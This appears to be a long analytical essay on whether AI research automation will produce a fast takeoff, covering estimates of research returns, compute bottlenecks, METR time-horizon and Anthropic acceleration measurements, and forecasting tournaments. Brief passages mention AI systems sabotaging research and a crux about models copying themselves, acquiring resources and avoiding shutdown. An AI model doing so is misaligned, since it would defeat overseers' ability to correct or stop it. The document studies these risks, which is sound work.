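If r is 1.2, software would be about 4.5 times as efficient after two years as at the start, compared with about 3.7 times if r is 0.8. Those gains average 2.1-fold and 1.9-fold a year, and nobody can measure software progress nearly precisely enough to tell them apart. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

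Suppose A and B agree that r would be 1.2 in a fast takeoff and 0.8 otherwise, and that measurements of the total improvement are typically off by a factor of two. If the two-year measurement exactly matches the prediction for r = 1.2, the likelihood ratio in favor of a fast takeoff is only about 1.04. A's probability of a fast takeoff should rise from 60% to 61%, and B's from 5% to 5.2%. After nearly four years, when the predicted improvements are 32-fold and about 10-fold, a perfect match would raise the ratio to only about 4.4. Repeated measurements would add less evidence than they seem to, because they often rely on the same few models and benchmarks.

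The past is even less informative, because research inputs were growing the whole time. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) starts with a simple feedback model in which AI's research ability grows in proportion to itself, which gives exponential growth. Lermen acknowledges that progress already looks exponential. Compute has doubled about every seven months, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together, these trends are equivalent to compute doubling every 3.7 months, even if AI does no research, so a smooth exponential trend is very weak evidence for a feedback loop.

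### Published estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe fully automated research, so economists estimate r from research done by people. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that, on a logarithmic scale, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and inputs by 0.86, so r is 1.07.

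Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) used data from computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) also looked at language models. Ege Erdil and two colleagues used computer chess in 2024. The table gives the figures from Tadepalli's comparison, which also lists a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson.

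| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill have limited confidence in their own figures. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, which were heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies also misses academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly,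 so including them would raise r.

They also doubt the equation. Jones designed it for economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, but in an explosion inputs would grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. It has no hard limit on how much research people or AI systems can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost instant progress, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation also represents an explosion as growth in the number of AI researchers, whereas most people imagine them becoming cleverer. The difference matters because even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would be of little use.

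Tadepalli makes a similar complaint about earlier work, including the takeoff forecast that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027*. Treating research effort as a single quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because without more capability the tasks left to people become a bottleneck, and without more efficiency a company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

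The estimated returns were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above the threshold of 1. But when Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, only 49% produced an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion. It is better read as a sign of how little the published data can rule out. The model also omits the compute that companies need for experiments, which sceptics emphasise, and AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, which matters a great deal in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

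Even if r is above 1, how far an explosion would go depends on how much better software can get. Davidson and Houlden estimated this by interviewing people about possible improvements and asking reviewers to check the results. In a reply to criticism on LessWrong, one of them accepted that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than in their simulations. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions, so this criticism doesn't favour the sceptics.

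### A threshold that depends on an uncertain number

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, so the reported gain is 9% a point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback loop between AI and research seems to have been too weak to sustain acceleration over this period. Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, however.

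However, the 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency has tripled each year. If it has grown tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7% and the same 9% exceeds it. The threshold would rise again if research inputs have grown faster than assumed. This is quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The same productivity data can therefore support either conclusion, depending on growth rates that nobody outside the companies knows well.

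### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Even with unlimited AI researchers, a company would need compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate r at just below 1, using OpenAI's growth in compute spending and staff and an estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research costs. But if the number of chips is fixed, software improvements add only to the labour third of research effort. This cuts r by a factor of three, and the same correction puts all their other estimates of r below 1 as well.

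The factor of three assumes that more labour always helps but never fully makes up for missing compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for fixed compute, for example by designing small experiments carefully. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however much labour there is.

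Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity in two ways from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that they readily replace labour with compute, and the first estimate was 2.58. But the largest models grew enormously, so an experiment near that scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. When the input was instead the number of such experiments a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

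The same 27 observations support opposite answers about whether compute would prevent an explosion, depending on what counts as the input. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The data for the first version are better, but if it were right, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. The second version relies on their assumption that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models, and they warned that the result could be badly wrong if this ratio had changed.

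An elasticity below 1 doesn't necessarily rule out a fast takeoff either. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast, enough to fit a decade of it into four months. This maximum speedup is very sensitive to the elasticity. If compute and labour start with equal weight, the same formula gives a maximum of 4 times at 0.67 and 2 times at 0.5. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI post saying there is no good estimate of the elasticity.

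The ceiling also depends on how scarce compute already is. A comment on the Alignment Forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Bob could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligent AIs would speed up progress only by a modest factor. He would obviously be wrong, because labour is so scarce in his world. The argument for a low ceiling therefore needs evidence about which input is scarce now, as well as a value for the elasticity.

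Progress may also depend on the compute used for training itself. Epoch AI discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this pattern continued to the scale of recent models, the modern design would be over 20,000 times as efficient, mostly because of two innovations. Much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries could then come from using a few old ones at a larger scale, which a million AI researchers with fixed compute could not do.

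That extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments don't test improvements in training data, which might need less compute. Epoch AI also notes that many estimates of r assume software efficiency triples each year, and that its own guess of a 10-fold yearly gain would make an explosion much more likely. The post's author came to consider an explosion less likely, but not impossible.

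### Underdetermination, and what it allows

Philosophers say evidence underdetermines a theory when the same observations are compatible with a rival. In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, elsiejang1 applies this idea to CSET's finding. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. Every prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments or background conditions, and any of these could be at fault when a prediction fails.

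Forecasters who call a bottleneck temporary, or recent progress unrepresentative, are keeping their model and revising another assumption, much as Urbain Le Verrier did with Newton's laws. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit those laws predicted. Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing it, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory, which Einstein replaced in 1915. Le Verrier's approach was reasonable both times, and elsiejang1 argues that nobody could have known in advance which assumption to revise.

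But even when rival models fit the same data, some ways of rescuing a model are better than others. Astronomers could look for Vulcan, and their failure to find it counted against Le Verrier's explanation. If the fast side expects better software to let AI operate a mouse and keyboard, continued failure with good software would count against that view. If the slow side expects AI to automate only tasks that are easy to check, AI's success at choosing research directions would count against the slow view. And anyone who thinks AI will never automate more than 90% of current research tasks could not easily explain a 20-fold speed-up, because Amdahl's formula would cap the speed-up at 10-fold.

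A theory also becomes less credible as its failed predictions need more excuses. Suppose A explains three disappointments with three independent excuses, each of which A had given a 50% chance of being true. Under A's theory, the disappointments then had only a 1 in 8 chance of happening. If they were nearly certain under B's theory, A's confidence in their own theory should fall from 60% to about 16%. This works only if A commits to the 50% figures beforehand, since anyone can decide afterwards that an excuse was very likely all along.

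A measured acceleration would be harder for B to explain, but B could reasonably attribute it to what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves one part of an AI system while another part stays the same. If each part uses half the compute, even an infinite improvement in one of them only doubles overall efficiency. A spurt could look like the beginning of an explosion for a while, but B could not use that explanation for long, because a 32-fold improvement with fixed compute is far more than such a spurt could produce.

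The most useful evidence would test an auxiliary assumption directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate, which would show how much a shortage of compute holds them back. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this would add much to existing machine learning research, and would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks. Experiments at the largest scale are also too expensive for almost everyone but the leading companies. Even so, a randomised experiment would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which prices, staff, compute and model size all changed together. Toner and colleagues also favour collecting indicators, despite their doubts about how people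 will interpret them.

Without such experiments, A and B might have to wait for the growth curves to separate. How long that takes depends on how fast the process starts. With r at 1.2, five doublings take almost four years if the first takes 12 months, and less than four months if the first takes one month.

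## What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 have settled

A and B may have to wait years for the growth curves of rival takeoff models to separate. Since early 2025, though, researchers have timed the tasks that AI can finish, compared programmers who had AI with programmers who didn't, and given AI whole research projects to do alone. Some results surprised even the people who ran the tests, but forecasters have mostly been able to fit them into the views of takeoff they already held.

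### The length of tasks AI can finish

The best-known measurement is METR's "time horizon". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR has AI agents attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

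METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The people METR pays are new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less time. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

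METR's newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week would be about 17 times GPT-5's horizon. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and at that pace it would have reached only about ten hours by now.

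Forecasters' verdicts on this trend have changed over time. *AI 2027* had projected an 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. In August 2025, one reader of the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* called this strong evidence against the scenario's assumption that each doubling would come sooner than the last. Fifteen months later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that AI research was speeding up several months earlier than the scenario had projected. The two verdicts rest on different measurements, but anyone who had considered the question settled in August 2025 would have had to reconsider it.

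The growth of the horizon is much better established than its level. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its previous set, and from May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92, but at the current doubling time that is only about four months of progress. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the doubling time itself.

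The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would have seemed to improve faster than they really did while their horizons were in the easier range. This can't explain the growth since GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

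People who expect a fast takeoff predicted a shorter doubling time, but a single change in training methods would also produce one. Companies have made heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a computer can check them, as it can on METR's tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the main question about the new results is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

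Mathematics is the other field where reinforcement learning has driven gains, according to Newsroom America, and a computer can check the answers there too. Progress in both fields fits the slow side's prediction that AI would first automate the work that is easiest to check. The same progress would be expected before a fast takeoff, so on its own it should move A and B very little.

### Research without a clear right answer

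For a long time there was little evidence about work that computers can't check. Some AI-written papers had passed peer review, including one at the main conference of a language-processing association in 2025. But this was weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

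Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised "shadow evaluations". They took a research question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

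The human experts rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers objected to the drafts, often for the same reasons as the experts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

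The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper had been 30%.

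Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the reviewers complained about basic failures of reasoning, and most of the same failures recurred when the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. METR found a similar weakness in its November tests. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kapoor told reporters that the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

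People who expect a fast takeoff have two good replies. First, this kind of research may not be necessary. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving well-defined scores, at which agents already excel. Second, companies may find a way to train judgement. If AI reviewers can recognise weak research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would make judgement a checkable task. The experiment is only weak evidence that AI reviewers can recognise weak research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

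### How much AI speeds up programmers

None of these tests measures how AI affects the speed at which people work. METR measured this in early 2025, in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

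Sceptics took the trial as evidence that benchmark scores are a poor measure of how useful AI is in real work. Others pointed out that it tested early tools with developers who knew their own code unusually well. In a February 2026 update, METR reported that developers from the original trial now seemed to be faster with AI. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, and many developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. The original 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed now. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence on AI research automation consists of researchers' reports of their own productivity.

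Programmers have adopted AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of the new code at Google. They also warn that because AI is hard to fit into real work, it is unclear how much productivity rises when benchmark scores improve.

A firm that writes code faster doesn't necessarily release software much faster. By Amdahl's law, if writing code is a third of the work and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole job gets done only about 1.3 times as fast.

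Sceptics about diffusion expected quick uptake with uncertain gains. Their opponents can reply that AI will soon take over reviewing, testing and design as well. Tracking both code output and releases over several years would help to test that reply, because the gap between them should shrink if AI is removing the bottlenecks and grow if it is only speeding up writing code, which was already fast.

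### Acceleration inside Anthropic

AI companies build much of their own software and know their models' strengths, so they may gain more from AI than other firms do. At the CSET workshop in July 2025, an AI company employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated from inside Anthropic whether such help makes a company's models improve faster. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval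 of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If progress doubled and the effects of the causes add up, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level.

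The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a document published in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document was less definite, and METR calculated from its figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

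Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. She points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

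There are several reasons for caution. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest. Whether progress has accelerated at all also depends on the scale used to measure it. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. If each additional point on an index required a smaller real improvement than the one before, steady progress would look like acceleration, and nobody could tell from the index alone.

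Lewis's objection is correct in principle, but it applies equally to claims that progress is slowing, so anyone who uses it to reject claims of acceleration should also give up claims of a slowdown. The objection is also weaker when several different scales agree. METR's time horizon has been growing faster too, but its agreement with Anthropic's index counts for less than it seems to because both concern well-specified tasks.

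Forecasters A and B can put a rough number on evidence of this quality. Suppose, for illustration, that a real jump in the speed of research has an 80% chance of happening by now if a fast takeoff is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. If METR could observe the jump perfectly, the likelihood ratio would be 4. But suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time after a real jump and 30% of the time without one. The likelihood ratio of the report is then only 1.75, which raises A's probability of a fast takeoff from 60% to 72% and B's from 5% to 8%. Less redaction would make the evidence stronger even if METR's estimate stayed the same.

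### Indicators that could separate the takeoff models

Two groups have proposed further measurements. Participants at the CSET workshop identified three kinds of indicator: broad abilities such as completing long or "messy" tasks, benchmarks for AI research itself, and signs of how companies use AI internally. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and how many errors get past human reviewers. These oversight metrics matter for safety under any takeoff model, but they provide little evidence about which model is right.

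Many of the other proposals track only how much AI a company uses. A company that expects AI to be useful will buy more computing power and let agents run more experiments, whether or not progress then speeds up. The table compares the main proposals by what they could show about the explosion, fizzle, Amdahl's law and expanding pie models.

| Indicator | What it could show about takeoff |
|---|---|
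| Scores on coding and experiment benchmarks | Very little, because all four models predict that they will rise |
| Share of spending or compute that goes to AI | Very little alone, because it measures an input |
| Number of human researchers | Very little, because it may stay high until just before full automation |
| Scores on choosing ideas and setting research strategy | Sustained success would count against the Amdahl's law model |
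| AI alone compared with people and AI together | If people stop adding anything on any task, the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models are wrong |
| New kinds of work that people have to do | The expanding pie model predicts a steady supply and the explosion model doesn't |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Faster and faster gains from steady inputs would favour an explosion over a fizzle |

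The last indicator is the most important for A and B, since the explosion and fizzle models agree about almost everything else. Chan and colleagues consider it moderately to highly feasible, but warn that it doesn't show why efficiency improved. A company might have found better algorithms, collected better data or trained larger models, on which some algorithms work better. The input measures are nearly useless alone, but forecasters need them to interpret this indicator, because estimating the returns parameter r requires both.

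Comparing AI alone with teams of people and AI would probably be the best test of whether people remain a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues want researchers to make this comparison across many kinds of task, because AI does better alone on well-defined work but better with people on ambiguous work. Such trials are expensive, and time-tracking software would be cheaper. If employees will tolerate AI watching their screens, the software could show whether researchers are moving into new activities or mainly reviewing what AI produces.

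Indicators also differ in how early they give warning. Toner and colleagues expect benchmarks to show progress before internal company data does, because AI has to be able to do a job before companies can rely on it. They arrange research tasks on a ladder from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership. At the start of 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, but METR's judgement tasks and the shadow evaluations have since provided some early evidence there. Toner and colleagues worry that AI may succeed on those rungs only shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how long it takes to climb from one rung to the next. By that test, the time between agents mastering research engineering and writing good papers will be informative, and that period has already started.

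A takeoff inside AI companies might take a while to reach the rest of the world. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking sample efficiency, or how little data an AI system needs to learn a new task. If it improves as AI research becomes more automated, AI could move quickly into fields such as medicine and manufacturing. If it doesn't, companies would have to collect new data for each field, which would give governments more time to respond.

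The companies hold most of these data and release them selectively. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page safety documentation. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems for the most sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

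### Which arguments are over

Predictions that a particular benchmark would stay out of reach have done very badly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. If confidence in a slow takeoff depends on current AI failing at some well-defined task, it will probably lose that support soon.

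However, a saturated benchmark can't show whether later progress sped up or slowed down, because a model that barely masters the test and one that could do far harder work get nearly the same score. METR's time horizon measure nearly saturated too, and it stayed useful only because METR added longer tasks. Few people can spend weeks on a task just to provide a comparison, so METR increasingly has to estimate how long the hardest tasks would take a person.

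The measurements also show that AI agents can carry out long engineering projects. But by mid-2026, agents that had mastered the engineering still couldn't write an acceptable paper, so high scores on technical tests were not a sign that AI could do a researcher's whole job, as some people who expect a fast takeoff had thought.

The measurements have not settled whether AI will acquire research judgement as quickly as it acquired technical skill, or whether faster AI research will keep getting faster. The doubling in METR's assessment could be the start of an explosion or a single step to a faster, steady pace. If the acceleration is compounding, a repeat of the assessment should show progress well above twice the old rate, without a matching increase in compute. If it was a single step, progress should stay near twice the old rate, and A would have to explain why.

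## What debates, bets and track records have changed

Until somebody repeats METR's assessment of Anthropic, A and B could try to persuade each other. Since 2022, researchers have tested several times whether argument and information move forecasters who disagree closer to agreement. People who already held a considered view mostly kept it, even after weeks of discussion with capable opponents.

### A tournament designed to produce agreement

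The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on dangers such as AI and pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the organizers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into good shared estimates.

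Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

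Critics argued that the disagreement persisted because discussion had tailed off over the months, few of the experts could make the strongest case for AI risk, and participants had a dozen other questions to think about. If the critics were right, a longer and more focused debate between better-matched opponents should have brought the two sides closer.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they understand each other's views and look for evidence that would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected each to put the risk above 10%. The question was whether AI would cause an existential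 catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's position.

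The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Moving the median sceptic to the median concerned view would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end, compared with 28.5 for A and B's illustrative 60% and 5%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited how governments and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4. The project had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the small movement it caused.

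Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their accounts of their opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. The concerned group's list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' version left this out.

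That claim reverses the sceptics' main argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If extinction takes four independent steps, each with a 20% chance, its probability is 0.16%. If survival instead takes four independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is 59%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because of which outcome is assumed to need all four steps. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

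Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change somewhat more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could run studies together and look at the results, while FRI's participants could only name observations that might help by 2030.

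### Scoring the cruxes

FRI and the participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it did. FRI then calculated how likely they must think a catastrophe would be if the crux didn't happen, since the two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to their current estimate.

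FRI scored each crux by its value of information, or how much the answer should reduce a person's uncertainty. The calculation uses entropy, a standard measure that is zero when someone is certain and highest when they are at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))]

In FRI's example, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The answer would move her estimate by several points but remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, roughly as much as the concerned group's best questions did. When FRI instead picked the best question for each person, the median reduction in uncertainty was 5.3% for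 the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer to the concerned group's question. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, and trusted only their own side to judge such evidence. The five researchers include Paul Christiano, and nothing in his warnings in late 2026 suggests that he has halved his estimate.

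Some popular topics of debate were not cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, if AI wrote top-ten apps and published review articles by itself, or if the US government required companies to test AI before deployment.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much a crux should reduce the disagreement between two people. The crux that scored highest was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair of people, given invented names.

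| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

FRI combined their two forecasts of METR's finding into one, 22%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. On FRI's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the crux should then close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points. A simple weighted average of the two gaps gives 1.0 point. With either method, the pair would come closer only if METR found no dangerous abilities, because Yael would become a little less worried, and they would move further apart if METR did find them.

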